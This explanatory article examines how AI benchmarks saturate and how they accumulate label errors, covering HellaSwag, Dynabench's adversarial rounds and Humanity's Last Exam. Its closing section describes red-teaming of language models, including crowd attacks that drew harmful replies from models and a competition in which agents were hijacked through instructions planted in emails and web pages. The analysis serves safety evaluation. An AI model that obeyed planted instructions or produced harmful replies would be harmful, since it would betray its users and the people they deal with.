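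In αNLI, a third filtered test, models choose which of two explanations better connects the beginning and end of a short story. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on all three tests for two open models and for Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed options instead of writing text. The early models in the table were trained on each test's own training questions, while the 2026 models received no examples.

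| Test | Early model | People | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.8-27B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 47.3 | 95.6 | 82.9 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| WinoGrande | 79.1 | 94.0 | 61.6 | 76.3 | 91.4 |
| αNLI | 85.3 | 88.5 | 77.8 | 84.9 | 83.9 |

HellaSwag can no longer distinguish Qwen from Jev, and it barely distinguishes small open models from one another. In *Think Twice* (2026), Qwen3 8B averages 44.7 per cent over 44 benchmarks and OLMoE averages 29.4 per cent, but they score 79.4 and 78.0 per cent on HellaSwag.

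HellaSwag's answer key leaves little room for higher scores. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, used a Google model to review all 10,042 validation questions and checked a sample of its judgements against people's. The model found more than one correct ending in 8 per cent of questions and a wrong official answer in 1.1 per cent. A flawless model that picked at random between two correct endings would score about 95 per cent. An earlier blog post estimated that 36 per cent of the questions contain errors, but it examined only 300.

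Shortcuts have also returned to HellaSwag. Chizhov and colleagues found badly implausible wording in the wrong endings of 85 per cent of questions. Gemma 3 12B scored 79.2 per cent normally and 64.6 per cent without seeing the beginning of the text, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. These flaws passed the filter in 2019 because BERT could not reliably detect them, but later models can. Some of the improvement in HellaSwag scores with scale therefore comes from larger models being better at recognizing poor machine-written text.

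WinoGrande has held up better. Its options are single words, and the same Gemma model scored no better than chance when the researchers removed the sentence. They found grammatical problems in 39 per cent of the questions but did not estimate how many official answers are wrong. Jev's and Qwen's scores on the test still differ by 15 points, though Deußer and colleagues suspect that Jev was trained on questions from another old benchmark and advise caution with all old benchmarks.

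Model scores on αNLI have hardly changed since 2020, when RoBERTa-large reached 85.3 per cent. The human score of 88.5 per cent measures how often the majority answer from 100 new people matched the official answer. When those majority answers are used as the labels instead, people score 97 per cent. Much of the models' apparent closeness to the human score therefore comes from the official labels. On ANLI, Qwen and Jev both score 74 per cent.

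## Dynabench and collection over many rounds

HellaSwag became less useful once models surpassed the adversary used to build it. In September 2020 Facebook, now Meta, launched Dynabench, a website designed to address this problem. People on the site try to fool current models, and when models start to do well on one test, the organizers collect another using stronger models.

### How Dynabench works

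Dynabench began with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis (deciding whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral) and hate-speech detection. ANLI supplied the first three rounds for inference, and AdversarialQA supplied the first round for question answering.

According to Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), a new round can replace the current test when new models correctly answer most or all of the questions that fooled earlier ones. Those better models then become the adversaries. The post says this process "cannot saturate".

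Each round produces a fixed set of questions, but Meta AI argued that the more important measure was how often people could fool a live model. Kiela and colleagues call this the validated model error rate, which is the number of model errors that other people confirm divided by the total number of examples the writers submitted.

### What the error rate measures

The ANLI rounds show how this rate differs from accuracy on a fixed test.

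| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent model errors | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Verified model errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Mean number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Mean seconds per verified example | 199 | 355 | 284 | 337 |

Writers fooled BERT on about one attempt in five and the round 2 RoBERTa models on about one in twelve. Each round's test set can't show this improvement because it contains only the successful attempts. BERT would still have scored zero on its round's test set if writers had needed a hundred attempts for each success.

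The error rate also depends on the writers and the passages. Nie and colleagues say that a lower rate indicates a better model only if the writers stay equally good and the passages equally hard. In round 3 the rate rose slightly, even though the adversary had more training, because the new passages included news and fiction. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell from 8.1 to 6.9 per cent. The number of tries is also hard to compare between the first two rounds, because the limit per passage rose from five to ten. The limit stayed at ten in round 3, so the increase from 6.4 to 7.4 tries on Wikipedia is better evidence that the model had become harder to fool.

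Verification matters more as models improve. The human checkers confirmed 62 per cent of the apparent errors in round 1 but 49 per cent in rounds 2 and 3. This fits the earlier prediction that a larger share of a stronger model's apparent errors will have doubtful labels.

Better tools for the writers can also raise the rate at which a model fails. In the randomized study by Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, ELECTRA failed on 1.86 per cent of the adversarial questions that people wrote unaided. *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI* (Kiela, 2022) reports that the same model failed on 6.08 per cent, more than three times the unaided rate, when a second model suggested questions and answers to the writers.

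Kiela and colleagues report rates of 33 to 44 per cent for the four tasks and conclude that language processing is far from solved. Some of these figures are hard to reconcile with those of the individual projects. ANLI accounts for about 169,000 of the 170,000 inference examples and has an overall rate of 9.5 per cent. Even if every remaining example had fooled a model, the combined rate would be about 10 per cent, but they report 33 per cent. It is therefore safer to use the projects' own figures.

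### Four rounds of hate speech

For *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), 20 trained annotators wrote about 41,000 entries over four rounds. The adversary was a RoBERTa model of the same design in every round, so it improved because of new training data, not scale. The table gives each adversary's error rate in its own round and its macro-F1 on the test sets from all four rounds. These sets also include entries that the adversary classified correctly, so its score does not start at zero.

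| Adversary | Error rate | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 54.7% | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Round 2 | 34.3% | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Round 3 | 27.8% | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Round 4 | 27.7% | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

Training on the first round's entries doubled the score on that round's test but did not help on rounds 3 and 4, where the second adversary scored no better than the first. A developer who looked only at the first round's test would have greatly overestimated the progress.

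The fall in the error rate from 54.7 to 34.3 per cent also overstates progress in one respect, because about half the entries from round 2 onwards were earlier entries that annotators had edited slightly to reverse the correct label, without seeing the model's response. But Vidgen and colleagues argue that the annotators became more skilled, which would make the fall understate the improvement. Neither the error rate nor the test scores changed much between the last two adversaries.

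Results on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 test statements, provide some outside evidence of real improvement. Accuracy rose from 60 per cent for the first adversary to 95 per cent for the last. However, annotators in round 2 had received a list of known model weaknesses similar to those HateCheck covers, so HateCheck is not a fully independent test.

### Two rounds of sentiment

In the first round of *DynaSent*, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) searched Yelp reviews for challenging sentences rather than asking people to fool a model. They chose half of the sentences because the model's label clashed with the review's star rating. Five people then labelled each sentence, and the model was wrong on 47 per cent of them. In the second round, workers on Dynabench tried to fool a retrained model, mostly by editing real review sentences, and succeeded about 19 per cent of the time. The two procedures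 differ so much that the fall in the rate is weak evidence of how much the model improved.

The test sets are more informative. Potts and colleagues balanced each one so that its adversary would score exactly at chance, which means the set includes some sentences the adversary got right. The table shows average F1 scores.

| | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Ordinary Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
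| Round 1 adversary | 33.3 | 56.8 | 79.7 |
| Round 2 adversary | 81.4 | 33.3 | 73.1 |
| People | 88.0 | 90.0 | not measured |

The newer model leads by 48 points on the first test and trails by more than 23 on the second. Setting the adversary's score at chance instead of zero still left it at a disadvantage. The drop on Yelp reviews probably comes from a stricter definition of "neutral" in the new training data.

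The human scores also partly reflect selection. The tests included only sentences on which at least four of the five labellers agreed, so the labellers' average agreement with the official answer could not fall below 80 per cent. Because the selection rules fixed the adversary model's score and set a minimum for the human score, the gap between them is a poor measure of how far the model was from human ability.

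### Twenty rounds with a changing adversary, a fixed one or none

None of these projects had a comparison group. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, compared three collection methods over 20 rounds. One group of workers faced a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round, another faced the same model without retraining, and the third wrote without a model. To keep the cost manageable, all three groups wrote about the same ten passages, and each group produced 550 inference examples per round.

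The fixed adversary is a control for changes in the writers. Writers fooled it at a fairly constant rate throughout, but they fooled the retrained model less often over time. That decline was therefore probably due to the retraining and not to writers becoming tired or less inventive.

Wallace and colleagues then trained models on each collection and tested them on about 980 questions that researchers had written without a model in the loop. For the first four rounds, ordinary collection produced the most accurate model. By round 20, the most accurate model was the one trained on questions written against the changing adversary. It scored 84.4 per cent, while people scored 93.2 per cent. It made 26 per cent fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary questions, which implies that the latter scored about 79 per cent. Examples written against the changing adversary cost about twice as much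 each.

The advantage shrank when they trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same data. ALBERT scored 83.1 per cent when trained on ordinary questions, 84.6 on those written against the fixed adversary and 85.8 on those written against the changing one. The gap between the lowest and highest scores was 2.7 points, compared with about 5.5 for RoBERTa, so some of the benefit may have been specific to RoBERTa.

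On two outside tests, one drawn from MNLI, all three versions of RoBERTa scored about the same as the model before this training. The retrained adversary had become harder to fool on ten passages, but its inference had not measurably improved elsewhere. A falling error rate is therefore not enough to show that a model has improved at the task in general.

### Why more rounds may stop helping

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses an idealized version of the process. In each round, developers train a model that gets at most a fraction ε of the current mixture of questions wrong. Writers then find every kind of question the model gets wrong, and the organizers add these to the mixture, giving each round's failures equal weight. After three rounds, the three models vote on each answer.

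The vote can be wrong only if at least two models are wrong. In the second round, the first model's failures make up half of the mixture, so the second model can miss at most a fraction 2ε of them and stay within its allowed error. The first model errs on at most ε of all questions, so both are wrong on at most 2ε² of them. The same reasoning gives 3ε² for the first and third models and 6ε² for the second and third. The vote is therefore wrong on at most 11ε² of questions, or 0.11 per cent if ε is 1 per cent.

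Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, further rounds cannot guarantee an error rate of a lower order than ε². As more rounds enter the mixture, each earlier one carries less weight, and a model can lose what it learned from those rounds while still meeting its overall error target. This is a worst-case result, so a given project need not stall. In the experiment by Wallace and colleagues, the changing adversary was still improving relative to the alternatives long after the third round.

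In theory, label errors make the outlook worse, because mislabelled questions keep returning to the mixture. Shirali and colleagues show that the collection then concentrates on them and no longer represents the task. The lower confirmation rate in ANLI's later rounds suggests that collection in practice is also pulled toward mislabelled examples, although human verification removes many of them.

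### What became of the platform

Changing the test makes it hard to compare models over time. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by having developers upload their models to the platform, so that the organizers could run old and new models on the same rounds. *Dynatask* (2022) extended the platform so that other researchers could create tasks. Kiela and colleagues later moved the code to MLCommons, which runs the MLPerf hardware benchmarks and formed a working group to develop the code further.

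The claim that the process cannot saturate holds only while people can find failures at an acceptable cost. An ANLI example cost about a dollar to write and validate, compared with 50 cents for SNLI and 64 cents for MNLI. Kiela and colleagues expected costs to rise as models improved. At ELECTRA's failure rate of 1.86 per cent, unaided writers need more than fifty valid questions, on average, to get one that the model fails and that can go in the test.

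ANLI's old rounds still separate models in 2026, with the eight models compared earlier scoring from 51 to 78 per cent. The original papers on the hate-speech and sentiment rounds report results only for RoBERTa models from 2020, so we can't tell from them whether those rounds are still useful. But the hate-speech scores suggest that the first round quickly became less useful, since a model of the same size reached 90 after one round of retraining.

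### The case against adversarial benchmarks

Bowman and Dahl argue that a test made of the failures of one model, the adversary, rewards other models for being different from it, whether or not they are better. A developer could exploit this by avoiding the data used to pretrain the adversary, so that the new model makes different errors. The test also leaves out skills the adversary has mastered, so it may not reveal that a new model lacks them.

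Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that if a model ever makes an error, someone can in principle collect enough similar errors to build a test on which it scores zero. That absolute score would not show how common the errors are. Someone could build such a test for people too, since even a careful reader will sometimes disagree with the majority on a judgement call, and the test could consist entirely of those cases.

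Bowman uses "underclaiming" for statements that make the best current systems seem much less capable than they are. Talmor and colleagues, for example, cited ANLI to support the claim that language models ignore negation. Other papers continued to cite a 2017 result as a limitation of neural networks in general, even after a newer model had improved on it. In that study, Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to SQuAD passages, and the best model they studied scored 39 F1 on one version of the test, compared with 81 on ordinary SQuAD. By 2019, XLNet scored 69 on that version and 89 on ordinary SQuAD.

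Bowman warns that such claims can backfire. Companies that see a system working well may stop listening to researchers who say it doesn't, even when they warn of real harms. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for the effects of more capable systems.

In the 2022 talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman concluded that these sets cannot measure relative ability either. Bowman still recommended adversarial collection for training models, analysing their weaknesses and comparing the robustness of a known group of models. For benchmarks, Bowman would have careful workers collect a representative sample of the task and validate it thoroughly, even if the test is small.

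### The reply from Dynabench's developers

Kiela and colleagues anticipated several of these objections in 2021. Their strongest answer is that Dynabench mainly measures how often people fool a live model. The argument about zero scores does not apply to that rate, because a model that seldom errs will have a low rate even if all its errors end up in a test.

For the stored tests, the Dynabench paper recommends using adversaries with different designs, as in a fourth round of inference questions. It also recommends reporting results on every round together with a good ordinary test. The paper accepts that scores from different rounds are not comparable, and notes that researchers already accept this in annual machine-translation competitions. It concedes that no choice of adversaries can account for models that do not yet exist.

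### Which points the evidence settles

Bowman is right about adversaries and their close relatives. The sentiment models swap ranks depending on which of them served as the adversary, and BERT and RoBERTa do the same on ANLI. The reversal on ANLI is hard to reconcile with Kiela and colleagues' statement that the dataset did not show dramatically different results across models. The ranking changes that Phang and colleagues found after filtering also support Bowman's view.

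Adversarial tests can measure the relative ability of models unrelated to the adversary, so the claim that they cannot is too broad. For example, the difference in size between the two OLMo models showed clearly on ANLI but barely on MNLI.

Adversarial collection could in principle reduce human accuracy to zero, but tests like ANLI prevent this by keeping only questions on which human checkers agree with the label, which also raises the human score. Because the questions had to pass this check and fool a model, the selection created part of the gap in favour of people. Kiela and colleagues therefore went too far when they took GPT-3's near-chance results on ANLI as evidence that models were still far from human performance.

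The two sides agree most about live testing. Bowman and Dahl support competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in different systems, a measure close to Dynabench's error rate. A fair comparison would give the same writers the same passages, tools and time against every model. The ANLI, hate-speech and sentiment projects each changed at least one of these conditions between rounds, so their falling error rates are weaker evidence of progress than directly comparing the old and new models would have been.

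## Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions kept because models failed them

Crowd workers wrote most of the questions in the earlier cases, and the models used to test those questions have long been replaced. By 2024 the best models scored above 90 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that had been a standard measure of progress. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data-labelling company Scale AI responded by asking specialists for the hardest questions they could write, and kept only those that leading models got wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting 2,500-question test, usually called HLE.

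### Six adversaries and two rounds of review

Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper for anyone whose question they accepted.

When a contributor entered a question, up to six models tried to answer it. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could read images, so they tried every question. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview tried only the questions without images. To pass, a question with a number or short phrase as its answer had to defeat every model. Multiple-choice questions, which make up 24 per cent of the test and have at least five options, could pass if one model was right, to allow for a lucky guess.

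Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts and about 13,000 passed, so even specialists competing for prizes usually wrote questions that at least one model could answer. If the six models together solved 81 per cent of the attempts, the best of them must have solved at least 14 per cent alone, and probably far more, since able models tend to solve the same questions. Models would therefore have scored much higher at first on a test made from all the attempts than they did on HLE.

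Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the surviving questions against a rubric and suggested improvements. In a second round, the organizers and expert reviewers approved about 2,700 public questions and a separate private set. Reviewers did not have to check a contributor's full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

After publishing the test, the organizers paid a bounty for reported errors and removed the questions whose errors they confirmed. They also looked for questions that models answered correctly only with web search, and removed those a person could easily look up. They added some replacements from a backup pool and finalized the set of 2,500 questions in April 2025.

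### The adversaries and their contemporaries

The table gives the scores Phan and colleagues report for early models on the final version. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini cannot read images, so their scores cover only the text questions.

| Model | Adversary? | HLE score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
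| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | No | 13.4% |

The adversaries score above zero because their answers vary from run to run and they sometimes guess correctly. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would earn up to 4.8 per cent of the total, so three of the four adversaries score no better than chance.

If selection had put the adversaries at a large disadvantage, equally able models that were not used in the screening should score well above them. The best comparison is DeepSeek-R1, which scored slightly below o1 in DeepSeek's own tests on MMLU and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On HLE it scored half a point above o1, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. xAI's Grok 2, a weaker model that was also not used in the screening, scored about 3 per cent, no better than the adversaries of its generation.

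The comparison with o1 is flawed because o1 may have screened only some of the questions. OpenAI didn't release the full version until December 2024, when much of the collection was over. o1 probably repeats many of the errors of its close relative o1-preview, which was available earlier, but it may still be less disadvantaged than a model that screened every question. The comparison of Grok 2 with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't have this problem, because both of those models were available throughout the collection.

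The jump in ANLI's first round was far larger, nearly 48 points, probably in large part because it had only one adversary. In the earlier worked example, an equally able model's score fell from 45 per cent with one adversary to 28.5 per cent with two. The same calculation gives 16 per cent with six adversaries, because questions that six models miss are rarely easy for a seventh. Most of HLE's questions also aren't multiple choice, so a model is less likely to get them right by luck.

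o3-mini's score of 13.4 per cent is harder to interpret. OpenAI released the model within days of HLE, and it beat o1 by more than 5 points. Some of that lead may come from the selection of questions against o1, but o3-mini was also particularly strong in mathematics, which accounts for 41 per cent of the questions. Attributing the whole lead to selection therefore gives a generous upper estimate of the jump.

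### From 8 to 55 per cent

Later scores come from several testers. Scale Labs runs the official leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*. The February 2026 figure comes from *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit discussed below. The last figure comes from the *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently.

| Date | Model | Questions | Score |
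|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | All | 8.0% |
| Mid-2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All | 21.6% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | All | 25.3% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Text only | 40.4% |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | All | 46.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Text only | 55.5% |

The score on Humanity's Last Exam rose 17 points from o1 to GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1's result suggests that about half a point of this came from testing a model that wasn't used to filter the questions. The estimate from o3-mini is higher, but still less than a third of the rise. Most of the early rise must therefore have another cause.

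Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would exceed 50 per cent by the end of 2025, but models without tools didn't do so until 2026. Tools raise scores even though the organizers removed questions with easily searchable answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 49.8 per cent without tools and 57.9 per cent with them in mid-2026, according to the blog post *Frontier Model Benchmarks Need Maintenance, Audits, and Rolling Updates*.

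Scale is only one possible cause of the rest of the rise. The models in the table also differ in their later training and in how long they reason before answering. Some may also have trained on the questions and answers, which are public. The organizers kept the private set partly to detect this, but Scale Labs does not report scores on it.

### MMLU and GPQA

MMLU's questions come from existing examinations and practice materials, and no model was used to select them. GPQA is a more demanding comparison because its developers also selected questions that were difficult, but for people rather than models. Specialists wrote multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field then answered them, as did skilled people from other fields, who could search the web. The specialists scored 65 per cent and the others 34 per cent, compared with 25 per cent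 for guessing. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions on which the specialists agreed with the official answer and most of the non-specialists answered incorrectly.

DeepSeek tested four of the early models on both exams when it released R1 in January 2025. The version of GPT-4o it tested may differ from the one Phan and colleagues used.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
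| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 49.9% | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.3% | 65.0% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8% | 71.5% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 91.8% | 75.7% | 8.0% |

Between GPT-4o and o1, the score rose 26 points on GPQA Diamond and 5 on HLE. After o1, GPQA Diamond had only 24 points left to gain, while HLE's best score rose 47 points in about nineteen months. Selecting questions that models at o1's level failed should produce this pattern, with scores flat below that level and rising steeply above it. A test that was simply very hard would produce the same pattern, so these curves cannot show how much of it comes from selection.

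GPQA's selection has a different effect because a physics question that is hard for a chemist with a search engine need not be hard for a language model, which has learned from text in both fields. GPT-4o could therefore score twice the chance level on questions that most non-specialists got wrong. Questions were not kept or dropped based on any model's errors, so the selection did not put any particular model at a disadvantage.

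GPQA's procedure also protects better against label errors. A wrong official answer makes non-specialists fail just as it makes models fail, so selecting questions that non-specialists fail would concentrate such errors too. But GPQA's second group of specialists had to arrive at the official answer themselves, whereas HLE's reviewers could see the answer and did not have to derive it.

Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its index of model ability on 4 September 2026, describing it as saturated. Less than eight weeks later, it replaced HLE with a smaller, revised version, although the best scores on HLE were far below 100 per cent (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

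### Wrong answers in biology and chemistry

FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, did the first large audit. After noticing odd answers while testing its own system on HLE, it used human experts and AI to review the biology and chemistry questions that have no images. In July 2025 it estimated that 29 per cent (± 3.7 points) of the official answers to those questions conflicted directly with published research.

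One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is synthetic, that scientists have made only a handful of atoms of it, each lasting less than a millisecond, and that theory suggests it would be neither a gas nor chemically inert. A model that answered radon, the rarest noble gas found in nature, would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question qualify for the test.

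FutureHouse blamed the test's incentives. Contributors had to find questions that models got wrong, and a question with a wrong official answer can meet that requirement. The short review made such errors harder to catch, as The Decoder also notes in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse released a smaller set of biology and chemistry questions that had passed its checks.

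Phan and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper. They had recruited students from leading American universities to solve samples of the questions in full, and they estimated the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4 per cent for the whole public set and 18 per cent for biology, chemistry and health. They argue that the rate depends on how many experts must object before a question is flagged. If one is enough, the rate for those subjects rises to 25 per cent, close to FutureHouse's estimate. They also consider HLE's overall rate similar to those of other well-known benchmarks.

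The reply narrows the dispute, but even 15.4 per cent is high beside MMLU, where Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6 per cent of questions contain an error. It is also several times the 2 or 3 per cent of ANLI's labels that a linguist disputed, which suggests that checking every answer matters more than whether a model was used to collect the data.

Selection could have produced these error rates even if the contributors were fairly careful. Models failed only 13,000 of the 70,000 attempted questions, so if nearly every question with a wrong answer key was among those 13,000, the screening multiplied the error rate by about 5.4. An initial error rate of 3 per cent would then become about 16 per cent after screening, and 5 per cent would become about 27. The calculation ignores the human review, which presumably removed some errors. It also doesn't prove that selection was responsible,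 since questions at the edge of a field are hard to check however someone collects them. Comparing error rates in the rejected and accepted attempts would test this directly.

### What happened when auditors corrected the test

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain because they could not establish the right answer. These figures overstate the number of wrong answers, because some revisions changed only the accompanying explanation, which does not affect scores.

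The scores give a better estimate of how many questions changed. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text questions before and after revision, and separately on those whose wording or official answer had changed. For most models, the gain on the full set is about 26 per cent of the gain on the changed questions, so the changed questions must make up about 26 per cent of the set. The last column gives each model's score on the unchanged questions, calculated from that share.

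| Model | All text questions, original | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected | Unchanged questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

Before correction, all four models did far worse on the flawed questions than on the others. After correction, all four did at least as well on the flawed questions as on the others, and Grok did almost twice as well. Many of these questions therefore seem to have entered HLE because their official answers were wrong or their wording was faulty, rather than because they were especially hard. This is good evidence for the prediction that selecting questions models get wrong concentrates label errors.

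Two things weaken the comparison between corrected and unchanged questions. Zhai and colleagues used models to check answers and suggest some corrections, so the corrected answers may favour what models tend to say, although human experts made the final decisions. The unchanged questions include the uncertain ones, some of which probably have wrong answers that lower models' scores on that group.

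The corrections also affect HLE's measurements of models' confidence. Models give a confidence figure with each answer, and the calibration error measures the gap between that confidence and the model's accuracy. At release it was above 80 per cent for most models. Scale Labs calls this strong evidence that they make up answers, but keeping only questions that models fail would by itself make a model look overconfident. If a model is right on 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence, and a test keeps only the questions it got wrong, its confidence on that test will be far too high. Wrong official answers also raise the calibration error. The corrections lowered GPT-5.2's error on the changed questions from 63 to 28 per cent.

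### How much room the test has left

These audits imply different maximum scores on HLE. If 15.4 per cent of the official answers are wrong, a flawless model would score about 85 per cent. Zhai and colleagues changed 26 per cent of the text questions. If all of those were impossible to get right as first published, a flawless model would score 74 per cent, or less if many of the uncertain questions are also faulty. Claude Fable 5's 55.5 per cent is well below both figures, so disputed answers had not yet stopped scores from rising in August 2026.

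The organizers expect models to reach what Scale Labs calls the "noise ceiling" of the original, so they maintain a second version, HLE-Rolling, as an alternative. The September 2026 update corrected errors that outside experts and the organizers had found over the past year. It also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set, so HLE-Rolling scores can't simply be added to the curve of scores on the original.

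HLE-Diamond, the revised version that Artificial Analysis adopted in October 2026, has 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 68 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64. Both score 78 per cent on reasoning, but Opus 5.5 scores 58 on knowledge and GPT-6 Astra 50. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with open or soon-to-be-open weights, scores 37 per cent overall, so the test still separates leading models by a wide margin.

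## Red-team attacks on models of three sizes

A model improves on Humanity's Last Exam by getting more answers right. A more capable model won't necessarily score better on a safety test, because it can understand a harmful request and still carry it out. Anthropic studied how size affects safety by paying people to attack its own models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes 38,961 attacks on twelve models.

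### Twelve models under live attack

The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four versions:

- The plain model was a pretrained language model with one sample conversation in its prompt, so that it would reply like an assistant.
- The prompted model had fourteen sample conversations showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The rejection-sampling version wrote sixteen replies at each turn. A second model, called a preference model, ranked them by harmlessness, and the worker saw only the two least harmful.
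- For the last version, Anthropic used reinforcement learning from human feedback, training the prompted model to write replies that the preference model rated highly.

The 324 crowd workers, all in the United States, chatted with randomly assigned models without knowing which version they faced. They chose their own topics and tried to get the model to say something harmful. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The 52-billion-parameter prompted model received 17,739 attacks because the workers' choices on it became the training data for the preference model. The other eleven models received between 1,151 and 3,081 attacks each.

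This comparison is fairer than one across Dynabench's successive rounds, because one pool of people attacked every model under the same rules. However, about 50 workers made 80 per cent of the attacks. The main results held when Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for each worker's skill, the harmfulness of the worker's aim and the recruitment platform, but they did not adjust for practice. Many attacks on the prompted model had to come first because two of the other versions depended on them, so workers may have been more skilled by the time they attacked the better-protected models.

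### How the study scored harm

After each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. On average they reported success about 35 per cent of the time. The preference model also scored every reply for harmlessness, and Ganguli and colleagues used the lowest score in each conversation as a second measure.

The researchers also had three other people rate 1,000 of the conversations, half with the largest prompted model and half with the largest model trained on human feedback. Agreement among the original worker and the three reviewers was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and also leaving out the original worker raised it to 0.55. What counts as a successful attack is much less settled than what counts as a wrong inference label. In ANLI, other people confirmed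 the writer's label about 85 per cent of the time.

### What changed with size

The models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, as measured by the harmlessness score, while the other three versions showed a flat trend. The rejection sampling version was the hardest to attack overall, often because its replies were evasive, and the largest human-feedback model matched it. Both versions still sometimes gave harmful replies.

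The workers' own ratings show no clear trend with size for any version, including the one trained on human feedback. One possible reason is that workers judged success relative to the model they were attacking, and counted a mildly rude reply from a very guarded model as a success. Another possibility is that larger models only learned to satisfy the scorer better, since Anthropic had trained the human-feedback models to score well with a preference model and then measured their safety with a score of the same kind.

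Each human-feedback model was trained using a preference model of its own size, so the 52-billion-parameter version had a larger preference model as well as more parameters. The study is reasonable evidence that safety training works better at larger scale, but its results don't separate the benefit of a larger model from that of a larger preference model.

In Anthropic's earlier work, prompting with the fourteen sample conversations made models, especially the largest, less toxic on a fixed set of test prompts. But when workers attacked the models live, they succeeded about as often against the prompted models as against the plain ones. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed test prompts were less adversarial than a person in conversation. A developer who ran only the fixed test would have overestimated how well the sample conversations protected the model against a determined user.

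### Fresh attacks and replayed attacks

People devised attacks on each of the twelve models while talking to it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call these direct attacks, as opposed to transfer attacks, which worked on one model and are replayed on another. They argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if both validly measure quantities that it makes sense to compare. They liken comparing mismatched quantities to judging a new medical treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival.

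The attack success rate on stored attacks can differ greatly from the rate on fresh ones. Suppose fresh attacks succeed 35 per cent of the time against each of two models. A developer stores the attacks that worked on the first model, so its attack success rate on the stored set is 100 per cent. If the two models' failures correlate at 0.4, the formula given earlier for equally able models implies that the second resists 39 per cent of the stored attacks, since 0.65 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.39. Its attack success rate is therefore 61 per cent. The apparent 39-point improvement comes entirely from changing models, since fresh attacks succeed equally often against both.

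*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents through instructions planted in material the agents read, such as emails and web pages. Participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

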